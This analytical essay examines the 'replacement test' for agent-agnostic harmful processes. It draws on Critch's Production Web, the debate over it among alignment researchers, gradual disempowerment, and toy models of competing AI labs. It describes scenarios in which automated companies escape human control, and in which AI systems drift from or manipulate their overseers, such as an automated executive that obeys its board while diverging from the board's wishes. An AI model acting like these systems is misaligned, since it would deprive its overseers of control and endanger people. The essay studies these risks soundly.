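# Robustness to replacing participants as a test for agent-agnostic harmful processes

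## The replacement criterion and its origin

The replacement test is a way to find out how far a harmful outcome depended on the particular people, companies or machines involved. It consists of replacing one participant with another in the same position and considering whether the outcome would have stayed largely the same. The original participant mattered if it would not have. If it would have, punishing or dismissing that participant will probably not prevent the next such harm, because the replacement will do much the same or others will compensate for any difference.

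Most research on risks from artificial intelligence has dealt with single systems, and in particular with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers or users want. Some harms may instead come from how many actors interact. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, named such cases in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which describes processes with "a robust tendency to play out irrespective of which agents execute which steps". An agent here is anything that makes decisions, whether a person, a company, a government or a piece of software, and "multipolar" refers to a future with several AI-enabled powers instead of one. An agent-agnostic process is a process among many actors whose outcome depends little on which of them carries out which step.

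### A walk to a restaurant

Critch's first illustration is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted for a minute, the rest keep going and the straggler tries to catch up. Critch calls this robustness. The walk is also agent-agnostic, which is a separate property. Someone always leads, but it matters little who. During the walk, different people move to the front and take more responsibility for knowing and choosing the way, while others drop back and follow.

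A process can be robust or agent-agnostic without being both. A tour party with one hired guide recovers easily from stragglers, but it depends heavily on who leads. People passing buckets along a line to a fire can stand in any order, but if one walks off, the gap may stop the water.

The replacement test is a natural extension of Critch's definition, because Critch's example of a group walking to dinner doesn't bring in anyone new. Distracting a walker is a temporary removal, which leaves the place empty until the walker comes back. A change of leader is a role exchange, in which the same people trade places. The test's result will depend on the replacement pool, the set of possible substitutes from which the newcomer comes. Another friend of the group would walk along to dinner. A passer-by who had already eaten might not, though the others would probably still arrive.

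In the walk example, Critch notes that it can be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group not to go than by persuading that person alone. Critch believes, by analogy, that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not avert a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the structure around it. The example also shows that "robust" is a slightly odd word for the walk. The walk survives almost anything one member does, but Critch describes the group's consensus as fragile, and a good argument put to everyone at once could end it.

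### The Production Web

The main example in Critch's post is the Production Web, a story told in several versions. In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies turn it into "management assistant" software. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and companies that hold back from using it begin to fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another and with a new kind of manufacturer that can build almost anything with robots. Eventually, the group needs nothing from outside. One of these companies develops an engineering assistant, which can also upgrade the management software.

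Banks are too slow for these companies, which move to purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can make a legal case that consumers were harmed. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary for everyday life to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, and humanity dies out.

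Version 1b reverses the order of automation, so the software replaces engineers first and a company in the web later builds the assistant that replaces managers. In Version 1c, management is automated first again, but some banks keep up with the flow of transactions by automating themselves. Governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but a few countries loosen their rules to attract business. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose significance. Critch ends all three versions by writing that the web escapes human control no matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, as long as they eventually do.

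The different versions of the story exchange roles among the participants. Engineering software and management software trade places at the start of the sequence, and automated banks do in one version what digital currencies do in another. A fourth version changes the speed and the participants but ends the same way as the others. In it, a company releases open-source bargaining software, which developers use to build decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that strike deals and collect their share through automatic contracts. Five of these organisations exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, and at the start of the second year some of them begin covering the Earth with factories that build factories.

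The stories are weak evidence because Critch wrote the same ending into every version. The variations show which details Critch thinks make no difference to the outcome. Beyond that, Critch appeals to the reader's judgement, arguing that anyone who finds the stories fairly easy to imagine probably does so because the market forces behind them seem realistic.

The variations are also narrower than they look, because versions 1a to 1c change the order of events but the companies that matter always automate when it is profitable. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) retold the story with some companies that insist on keeping human workers integral to their operations. These companies cannot match the prices of their automated competitors, and in the end almost every company has either closed or automated completely. This is closer to a test with different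 participants, but it is still a story, and critics such as Paul Christiano doubted that the story would end the same way if the AI systems really served their owners.

### Competitive pressure as a control loop

A robust process reaches the same outcome even when the details change. Critch's explanation is that such a process probably has a control loop, feedback that pushes it back on course after a disturbance. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce.

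Suppose one company decides to keep its human managers. It negotiates more slowly and charges more than its automated rivals, so it loses business to them. It can then shrink and close, leaving its remaining customers to the rivals, or it can automate too. Either way, the economy returns to the same path. Critch makes the same point about banks. Whether automated newcomers displace them or the banks automate, machines end up managing money.

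Critch and Russell's analysis of the retold story adds a detail that strengthens the loop. Companies gain by automating internally, and also by dealing preferentially with other automated companies, which close deals faster. Holding out should therefore become a greater disadvantage as more companies convert, because fewer partners will be willing to wait for the holdout. Meanwhile, people cannot agree on when or how much to slow the trend. Once the automated companies supply and buy from one another in a closed circle, nothing in production or consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being.

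The walkers also have a loop, but a gentler one. A walker who falls behind catches up in order to get dinner, while a company in the Production Web conforms to avoid bankruptcy, whatever its board would prefer.

The stories rest on the empirical assumption that the loop puts very strong pressure on participants. An admiring reviewer of the post on LessWrong questioned this. The scenarios have a large part of the economy always making the most efficient change, but big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against a product. If the penalty for holding out is small, a holdout survives, and it starts to matter who the participants are. Competition can also push in different directions. Critch's examples include AI companies "racing to the bottom" on safety, where a company that keeps its standards falls behind, but Critch adds that policy research has found precedents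 for races to the top and to the middle.

Feedback other than competition can also sustain such a process. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, employers use a public algorithm to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and because unemployment predicts property crime, they arrest more unemployed people. News of the arrests feeds into later predictions. If any one employer were replaced, the applicant would still face all the others. This feedback amplifies a pattern, whereas competitive pressure corrects departures from one, but replacing a single participant makes equally little difference in both cases.

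Critch looks for control loops because they allow predictions and interventions without knowledge of the details. One could describe the destruction of humanity as the work of numerous agents, each playing a significant part and none the main one, or as the result of competitive pressure that gradually excluded people from control. Critch regards these descriptions as compatible, like the chemical and biological descriptions of a body, but they suggest different remedies. Critch wants both to give every agent strong preferences against human extinction, as the first description suggests, and to reduce the pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another, as the second suggests.

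### Other statements of the idea

The underlying counterfactual is older than Critch's term. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to dividing AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories direct attention to a single agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose better conduct would have made harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which assumes that in many situations the level of risk would barely change if one agent behaved differently. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off. Risk that arises more from actors' incentives and environment than from anyone's malice or error has since become known as structural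 risk.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a later post written with Jess Whittlestone, explains the avalanche image. Many hikers could trigger the avalanche, so preventing it through the hikers would require stopping every one of them. The post calls this essentially the same idea as Critch's. The two ideas are close, but the avalanche has no control loop that steers the snow back after a disturbance. There are simply many possible triggers, so if one careful hiker avoids starting a slide today, another may start it tomorrow. Critch also noticed this difference, remarking that Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to the loops that make such processes persist.

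A second difference, between replacing an agent and changing the agent's behaviour, matters more for the test. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off, fearing that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Another engineer from the same industry might well have left the brake off in the same job, but if the original engineers had left it on, the collision probably would not have happened. The crash therefore looks robust to replacing the engineers but quite fragile to changing their decision. Anyone who reports that "it would have happened anyway" needs to say which of these changes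 they mean.

Rohin Shah, who summarised Critch's post for the Alignment Newsletter, gave the definition closest to a replacement test. Shah defined an agent-agnostic process as one in which the same general story arises even when the agents taking part change. Shah also widened the claim to say that the process is insensitive to how the agents work, as well as to which agents take part. This is a much stronger claim, because a market's outcome may depend on whether firms seek profit at all even if it doesn't depend on which of two profit-seeking firms automates first.

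Shah and Dafoe later co-authored *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of highly general AI. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This test differs from the 2019 one. A change that halved the chance of a disaster would not leave the risk "basically" the same, but it might still fail to prevent the disaster. The definition also covers only single changes, not what would happen if ten developers changed course together.

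Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, emphasized roles rather than replacement. Commenting under the post as tkgilbert, Gilbert explained that "agent-agnostic" refers to settings in which roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. In such settings, Gilbert said, one should look at whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether companies are likely to capture their regulators and whether unions exist. This is a claim about what explains decisions, but it implies that a new occupant of a role should decide much as the old one did. On Gilbert's view, breaking up a monopoly should therefore change more than selling it to a new owner, because only the breakup abolishes the role.

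### What the definition leaves open

Critch never set out a procedure for the test. Anyone who runs it has to choose how finely to describe the outcome, and that choice can determine the answer in advance. The Production Web uses a very coarse description, that humans eventually lose control. Under a finer one, such as "this company replaces its managers this year", the same events would count as a far less robust process. The tester also has to choose the pool of replacements and whether to replace participants one at a time or several at once. The restaurant example suggests that these two methods can give opposite results. Critch calls the roles in the walk "somewhat agnostic" as to who fills them, but never says how agnostic is enough.

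A process can pass the test without being harmful. Critch says that some agent-agnostic processes are good, and endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition between regulatory solutions as an attempt to create one that would protect society. Critch also points to high-reliability organisations, which have many beneficial processes and control loops that keep them running. Robustness is desirable in such cases, since a good safety procedure should not collapse whenever one conscientious employee leaves. Whether an outcome is bad therefore has to be established separately from whether it is robust.

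Harm from an agent-agnostic process can be contrasted with a one-off accident and with harm by a coordinated collective. A one-off accident depends on a particular error or fault and would probably not have occurred, then or later, without it. A coordinated collective is a group whose members act on a shared plan, agreement or decision procedure. Neither boundary is sharp in Critch's post, which includes "flash wars" that are both accidents and agent-agnostic processes, and mentions, without recommending it, an informal way of treating such a process as an agent in its own right. Critch and Russell distinguish collectives by accountability. They first ask whether a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology, and they speak of diffuse responsibility only when no such group is. The walkers on their way to dinner, who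 know they share a destination, look more like a unified group than like a market.

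## The dispute over what would happen if the participants were better

In the Production Web stories, replacing one profit-seeking company with another does not change the ending. Several commenters on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* instead imagined the same economy with AI systems that faithfully served their owners, and argued that the disaster would then mostly disappear. If they are right, the process is robust to replacing companies with similar ones but not with better ones.

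Nobody in the exchange had data, so the arguments, like the stories, are more useful for identifying the assumptions behind an ending than for estimating how likely it is.

### The case that aligned systems would prevent the disaster

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, thought the stories described the ordinary alignment problem. On Kosoy's reading, things go wrong because the management assistants and autonomous organisations do not pursue their individual owners' goals. Kosoy allowed that having many actors could add difficulties. Systems that serve different people might interact in ways that leave all of those people worse off. Aligned systems might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so any safety measure that reduces capability would put them at a disadvantage. Kosoy suspected that safety requires some sacrifice, and that aligned systems would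 therefore need a significant head start. So even on Kosoy's view, replacing only some of the participants with aligned ones might not be enough.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked Critch to point to the decision that goes wrong. The companies in Critch's story roughly maximise production, and Christiano didn't see why a company would have that goal if its systems were serving its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce about as efficiently as its rivals, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders. If drinking water ran short, its systems would work as hard to secure water as other machines work to secure electricity. Competition may determine how much companies produce and reinvest, but Christiano argued that it doesn't determine what people do with the result. He concluded that the story is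 risky precisely to the extent that the AI systems in it are misaligned.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, applied the substitution to governments. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. Shulman argued that if the leaders of these powers had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn them that unregulated competition was going to kill everyone, including the leaders. The powers that could force a slowdown are few enough to bargain with one another and rich enough to accept a large cost. Shulman saw an exception if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

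Critch was less confident about the governments, and gave at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century through a race to the bottom on control of their technology. Critch put the chance of a takeover by a single power or system at no more than about 3 percent. Shulman agreed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't, and that reasonably good alignment of each system with its user would remove most of the danger.

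Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a more limited objection in reply to a later review of the post. Kokotajlo accepted that Critch had shown that important problems can arise without agency being the cause, but thought that the biggest problems do concern agency, meaning AI systems that pursue their own goals, and that the post distracts from them. This objection is about which risks are largest, so one can accept it and still believe that agent-agnostic processes exist.

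### Critch's replies

Critch objected that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Critch saw it as a matter of degree, in which being very close to 1 is not the same as being 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero while 1 stays 1. The comparison fits if small departures from alignment compound and nothing corrects them. Critch acknowledged that systems close enough to full alignment might instead correct themselves towards it, but doubted that this would work for a wide range of systems.

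Critch then described how the departures might compound. At first, an automated chief executive meets regularly with its board, which corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because competitors are doing the same. Every board would like the others to stop, but they fail to reach a deal, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The executive has followed its instructions throughout, and the boards end up with an outcome none of them wanted.

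Christiano answered that this executive is plainly misaligned. Christiano considers it a central example of the alignment problem when a system keeps its owner happy with each decision but drifts away from what the owner really wants. Another commenter suspected that the two were imagining check-ins that took different amounts of effort. A system that needed check-ins might be only slightly misaligned if a small team could do each one in a couple of days, but it was seriously misaligned from the start if each one took a large part of the effort that went into training it.

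Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means, which matters for the replacement test. If it means "would never contribute to such a disaster", then replacing every system with an aligned one prevents the disaster by definition, and we learn nothing from the test. Critch seems to have suspected this, and asked whether people were inferring misalignment from the bad ending or from particular decisions. Christiano's criterion does not depend on the ending. He considered the systems in the stories misaligned because they could do something much better for their owners, knew this, and didn't care. One could apply that criterion to the automated executive before knowing how the story ends, though Critch's version of the executive, which warns the board and then obeys, would be a difficult case.

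Critch's main diagnosis was a failure of bargaining, in which everyone takes part in a system that everyone thinks is bad. An obvious objection is that clever, loyal AI systems should be good at bargaining. One commenter asked why the automated executives wouldn't independently warn their boards of the danger and begin brokering an agreement with other companies. Kosoy argued similarly that owners with aligned systems could ask them to design more cooperative successors. Critch expected bargains to succeed on simple objectives such as production and to fail on complicated ones such as safeguarding human values. That is plausible, since a price is easier to specify in a contract than what makes a life good, but this step most needs an argument if the negotiators are far more capable than people.

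Another commenter constructed an example in which almost-aligned systems do fail together. Two AI systems each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources. Their training leads them to play Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If the only equilibrium is ruthless competition for resources, they make the Earth uninhabitable. Because the commenter stipulated that there was no better equilibrium, the example shows only that two nearly aligned systems can produce a terrible result, not that they would. The commenter also thought that a system designed to do what people would approve of on reflection would play such an equilibrium only if people approved of it, which here they would not.

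Good intentions may also not be enough if the systems are incompetent. In a variation on Critch's flash war, a participant in the thread imagined military AI systems that serve their governments in good faith but are worse at strategy than anyone realises. They recommend threats of automatic retaliation, convince their leaders that the threats are safe, and start a war nobody can stop. Shulman found it unlikely that leaders would hand over such decisions completely to systems so bad at forecasting. The other participant replied that leaders might see the systems do well elsewhere and wrongly assume they were good at war too. A description of the substitutes therefore has to cover their abilities as well as their goals.

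### How strong is the competitive pressure?

If competition is as powerful as Critch's stories require, a group that insists on spending some of its wealth on human welfare should soon become insignificant when everyone else reinvests almost everything. But in Christiano's example, where the average saving rate is 99 percent and the group saves 95 percent, the group's share of the world's wealth falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

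Christiano didn't show his calculation, and the answer depends on what the saving rate is a percentage of. Economists usually mean a percentage of income. If everyone earns the same return on investments, wealth then grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate. While average wealth grows 10,000-fold, the group's wealth grows by a factor of about 6,900 (10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99). Its relative share falls to about 69% of what it was.

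Alternatively, people might save a fraction of their total wealth and consume the rest. If average wealth doubles each period, it grows 10,000-fold in about 13.3 periods. The group's share is multiplied by 0.95/0.99 each period, so it falls to about 0.58 of its starting value, which is closer to Christiano's "about half". The table adds two less favourable cases. In every row the average saving rate is 99 percent and average wealth grows 10,000-fold.

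| The group saves | Growth of average wealth | Growth of the group's wealth | Group's final share, relative to its first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of income | any pace | 6,900-fold | 0.69 |
| 95% of total wealth | doubles each period | 5,800-fold | 0.58 |
| 95% of total wealth | 5% each period | 4-fold | 0.0004 |
| 25% of income | any pace | 10-fold | 0.001 |

In the first two cases the pressure is very weak. The group loses some influence, but it is thousands of times richer and can spend its 5 percent on keeping people safe and comfortable. Christiano made this point, and thought that looking after human values costs so little that competition of this kind would make no real difference unless alignment itself turned out to be hard. Taxes would also typically move far more money from high savers to low savers than the group loses.

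The other two cases show that the result depends heavily on the group being almost as frugal as everybody else. A group that consumes 5 percent of its wealth every period does badly if the economy grows by only 5 percent per period. Christiano also put the global saving rate in 2021 at about 25 percent. A group that saved at this rate would end up with about a thousandth of its original share, though it would still be ten times richer than at the start. Whether this counts as a disaster depends on the outcome description. It is far from extinction, but it may well be a loss of control, especially if richer actors can take what they want by force. Christiano thought insecure property rights and war were the most obvious ways for such competition to cause harm.

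The same arithmetic applies to efficiency. A company that reinvests as much as its rivals but earns 9.6 percent a year instead of 10 percent loses share at the pace shown in the first row. If it earns only half their rate, its share falls to a hundredth. This explains much of the dispute, because Critch's stories compare automated companies with companies that keep slow human managers, where the gap could be large. Christiano compared automated companies that serve their shareholders with automated companies that do not, where the gap should be small.

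Even a large gap in efficiency may take a long time to matter. Adam Shimi, in the review Kokotajlo objected to, questioned whether the economy always makes the most efficient change (*All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies*). Shimi counted the post among the most important ever written on AI catastrophe, and expected that further work on the scenarios could deal with most of the neglected frictions. Until someone does that work, the stories probably overstate how quickly a holdout would fail.

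Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny but thought the danger lay in an earlier advantage. In his example, two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficient business and power develops within A and makes A more productive, in steps too small to alarm a regulator. B's leaders want to keep their influence, and the easiest way is to invest in the same kind of business or copy it. Both cultures now contain a power-seeking subculture. The two subcultures cooperate easily because they want the same simple thing, and they eventually overwhelm their host cultures.

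If this is right, the saving-rate calculation leaves out the main danger, which is that B changes its own character to keep up. Nobody has to drive B out of the market, and a good participant put into such a process would not stay good for long.

Christiano wasn't persuaded, and asked why the subculture was better at gaining influence in the first place, since otherwise others would have no reason to copy it. Christiano also doubted that the subcultures would cooperate, arguing that an American manufacturer would lose money and fall behind if it gave its methods to a Chinese one for free. Selling them for as much as it could get would benefit both the manufacturer and the United States. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why the monopolies would bargain better than the societies around them,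 and Christiano and Critch did not settle the question.

### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano's aligned company serves its shareholders, but most people depend much more on wages than on shares. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason this could matter even if the technical problem of alignment were solved. They consider how humans could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. They write that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient" to prevent this.

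Their argument begins with two reasons institutions serve people: people can steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and institutions need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, so companies need both workers and customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages largely disappear, and unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, households can buy less. Companies then have less reason to make what households want. Strikes lose their force because employers no longer need the strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to represent its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence it. As in Critch's stories, anyone who resists the pressure to automate is eventually replaced by someone who does not.

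None of the early steps requires an AI that disobeys its owners. A company whose AI perfectly carries out its owners' wishes may still dismiss all its staff, because the owners want to. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have a good answer to the claim that AI that obeys its owners would protect everyone.

Kulveit and colleagues have a weaker case that people in general, including the owners, would lose out. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have a shrinking part in economic decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. The saver whose share falls to 0.69 suffers a mild form of relative disempowerment. In an extreme form, they imagine almost all economic activity going into vast computing projects with goals irrelevant to humans. Christiano's question applies here too, because if every system served some person,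 somebody must have wanted those projects. Kulveit and colleagues allow that the systems might instead belong to nobody, or work too fast for their owners to oversee. But these are arguably failures to keep AI systems under their owners' control, which a critic like Kosoy would call misalignment.

Prices could cause absolute disempowerment. AI systems would compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, and might use them more profitably. People could then be unable to afford necessities even as the economy grew. For goods in fixed supply, a falling relative share does matter, because being 6,900 times richer is little help when the other bidders for farmland are 10,000 times richer. A share of 0.69 would still buy a lot of farmland, but a share of 0.001 might not, and people who owned nothing and had lost their wages would be worse off still.

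The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that feedback in gradual scenarios only reinforces the risk. Society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although conflict and organised resistance have repeatedly changed the course of technologies. The scenarios hold the attitudes of voters, workers and politicians fixed while everything around them changes. How people respond to AI will depend on how they interpret it, and the expectation of losing control could itself provoke a movement strong enough to change the outcome. Jedlička does not claim that aligned AI would be sufficient.

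Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and coordinate. They argued that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another, so companies that gain from automation would use their money to weaken resistance. Jedlička uses historical analogies to illustrate recurring patterns, but does not estimate whether the opposition would be strong enough to overcome these pressures. Still, the criticism identifies a gap, because calling the process robust would require considering what happens when the public and its leaders are replaced, as well as companies and machines, including with people much more willing to resist.

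### The choice of replacement pool

The two sides disagreed less than their long argument suggests. Rohin Shah commented that the Production Web depends on failures of both coordination and alignment, and that the story would no longer be very plausible if either failure were much less serious. Critch agreed, and so did not believe that the process would survive every possible change of participants. Participants who were all sufficiently aligned, or all sufficiently good at negotiating, would probably stop it.

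Critch doubted that companies would choose such systems. He expected them to deploy AI once it was reliable enough to give them a competitive advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe for humanity when everyone uses it. Christiano also thought that many businesses would be reasonably happy with a misaligned system if it seemed to do good work and passed its audits. Christiano saw this as a reason to work on alignment, to improve the systems companies could choose from, while Critch saw it as a reason to work on cooperation as well, to change which systems they would want.

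Christiano and Shulman also replaced different numbers of actors. Christiano's saver is one careful group among people who reinvest nearly everything. Shulman's example gives all the major governments honest advisers, which makes an agreement between them much easier. Evidence about whether the first careful company could survive is little help in predicting what would happen if all companies were careful, and vice versa.

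The claim that the outcome would have been the same with different participants therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the replacement pool. It may be true if the substitutes are the next most profitable companies in the same market, and false if they are systems that reliably serve their owners. Even with such systems, it may be true for people without property if the owners have no use for their labour. Two people can disagree about the claim while agreeing about everything that would actually happen, if they have different replacements in mind.

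## How to define and measure robustness to replacement

Anyone who says that an outcome "would have happened anyway" has made five choices, usually without stating them: whom to replace, where the substitutes come from, how many participants to replace at once, how precisely to describe the outcome, and how much the outcome can change, over what period, and still count as largely the same. The definition below is a synthesis that covers all five. Neither Critch nor later writers on agent-agnostic processes proposed it in this form.

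The definition starts with a harmful outcome, described precisely enough for two observers to agree on whether it has occurred by a given date. Let p(0) be the probability of that outcome with the original participants, and p(k) the probability if substitutes from a stated pool replace k of them at the same time. The process is robust to k replacements if p(0) − p(k) is no larger than a tolerance fixed in advance. For harms measured in amounts, such as deaths or money lost, p(0) and p(k) can be expected amounts instead of probabilities.

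Results in this form are clumsy to report. For example, one might find that replacing any two participants at once with typical rivals changes the probability of a release by the end of next year by at most ten percentage points. The detail is necessary because changing any of these conditions can turn a pass into a fail.

### Making the five choices

A participant can be a person, a company or a piece of software. Replacing a chief executive is a much smaller change than replacing the whole company, because the new executive inherits the staff, contracts, debts and board. With software, the tester also has to decide which parts to replace. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), experimenters built a society of AI agents and exchanged either the agents' personas (written descriptions of the characters they play) or their accumulated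 memories. Both exchanges made the recipients behave more like the donors, and exchanging memories had a slightly larger effect. An agent with a new persona and its old memories is therefore only partly a new participant. The same is probably true of an employee who takes over a predecessor's files and half-finished projects.

Robustness also depends on which participants are replaced. In a tour party of 19 tourists and a guide, replacing any one tourist makes no difference to whether the party arrives, but replacing the guide may matter a great deal. The average effect of a single replacement makes the party look robust, while the worst case shows that it isn't, so it is better to report both.

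Baseball statisticians have had to choose a replacement pool. Their measure, Wins Above Replacement, estimates how many more games a team wins with a given player than with a "replacement-level" one, roughly a player any team could hire cheaply at short notice. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, a psychological study of responsibility, mention this measure together with the legal standard of what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's place. The two standards can give different results. If most firms in an industry cut corners, a typical substitute would have cut them too, but a reasonable person might not have. A pool used to predict what follows a dismissal should consist of the people who would probably get the job. Using a pool of better participants, like the aligned systems in the dispute over Critch's stories, shows whether they would help, but not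 whether anyone would choose them.

Swapping participants one at a time shows whether any single one is indispensable, but not whether they back one another up. For example, a twin-engined aircraft can fly on either engine, so someone who only tested shutting down one engine at a time might wrongly conclude that it needs neither.

How an outcome is described is closely tied to the period chosen. Suppose that replacing a laboratory's director would delay a dangerous release from March to September. The replacement would prevent "a release by June" but not "a release by December", so only the second outcome is robust to it. If a defence against the system will be ready in July, the delay is extremely valuable, but only the description with the June deadline shows that the replacement matters.

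A tolerance in percentage points is misleading when the harm is rare. If a disaster has a probability of 1 percent, no substitution can lower it by more than one point, so the process passes a ten-point test even if a single swap removes the danger completely. The ratio p(k)/p(0) avoids this problem, but it can make a trivial reduction in a tiny risk look impressive, so it is safest to give both probabilities. A sensible threshold depends on what the swap would cost and what else one could do with the same money.

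### Five laboratories

Suppose five AI laboratories each release an untested system, and each would do so whatever the others did. Any of them could be replaced by a follower, which releases an untested system only when at least one rival has done so, or by an abstainer, which never releases one.

Suppose a follower replaces one of the five laboratories before any of them has released. The four original laboratories release, the follower sees this and releases as well, and the outcome "all five release" still occurs. Replacing two, three or four laboratories gives the same result, because one original laboratory is enough to prompt the followers to release. If all five are replaced, nobody goes first, so nobody releases.

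When abstainers replace the five laboratories one at a time, "all five release" stops being true after the first replacement, but "at least one releases" stays true until all five are replaced. If a single untested system could do the damage, the second description is the one that matters, and replacing one reckless laboratory with a scrupulous one achieves very little.

The followers' behavior comes from a control loop whose effect depends on timing. If five followers took over after the original laboratories had released their systems, each would see four rivals with untested products on the market and would keep releasing. The same five would release nothing if they took over before any system was out. A replacement test therefore has to specify the date of the swap as well as a deadline for the outcome.

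Robustness also depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose a substitute releases only after m rivals have released. All five laboratories then release as long as at least m of the originals remain, so the outcome fails at 6 − m swaps. That is five swaps if a substitute needs one rival to release first, four if it needs two, and two if it needs all four.

In practice, nobody knows which kind of substitute will turn up. Suppose each one independently has a 10 percent chance of being an abstainer and is otherwise a follower that releases if at least one rival does. The probability that all five release is 90 percent after one swap, 81 percent after two, 73 percent after three and 66 percent after four. With a tolerance of 20 percentage points, the process is robust to two replacements but not to three.

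Some groups of AI agents are as fragile as the five laboratories with abstainers. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Nguyen-Lam and Han, 2026) reports a game in which six players contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds and may lose everything they have left if the pool misses its target. In groups that mixed agents from different models, one agent's shortfall in the last round could cause a group to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. A single bad substitute could therefore be enough to turn a good outcome into a harmful one in these groups.

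### Measuring the effect of one swap

In multi-agent learning, where several AI agents learn together, the agents may all share one reward, which doesn't show how much each contributed. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer simulated 168 agents that each chose a night to visit a bar with limited room. If every agent received the same reward for how well the whole week had gone, the effect of one agent's choice was very hard to distinguish from the effects of the other 167.

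The remedy was to reward each agent for the difference it made. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, give the usual formula for a difference reward, which in simpler notation is

D(i) = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by c).

G measures the global outcome, a is the actions of all the agents, and c is a default action for agent i. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i did, so any action by the agent that raises D(i) also raises G.

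Let G be 1 if all five laboratories release and 0 otherwise, and let the default action be not releasing. Then D is 1 for every laboratory. If G is instead 1 whenever at least one laboratory releases, D is 0 for every laboratory, because the other four still release.

This comes close to a replacement test, but the formula replaces an action instead of an agent and holds everyone else's actions fixed. With followers, replacing an action and replacing an agent give different results. Forcing one laboratory not to release prevents "all five release", so D is 1. Putting a follower in its place prevents nothing, because the follower reacts to its rivals and releases too. The Uber crash also showed that changing a decision can have a different effect from changing who makes it. Measuring replacement requires swapping in the substitute's whole way of deciding and then letting everyone respond,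 because a calculation that holds responses fixed leaves out any control loop.

In practice, difference rewards may not involve a substitute. According to *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), these methods either remove an agent's contribution or clamp it, which means fixing it at a set value. In the teams of message-passing AI agents that *The Trace Is the State* (2026) analyses, deleting an agent leaves an empty message, so every agent that would have read the real one receives something different. The resulting score mostly reflects whether anyone wrote a message, and much less whether this message was better than the alternatives. Removal can therefore make a highly replaceable participant look essential, just as taking one person out of a bucket line may stop the water even though almost anybody could have stood there.

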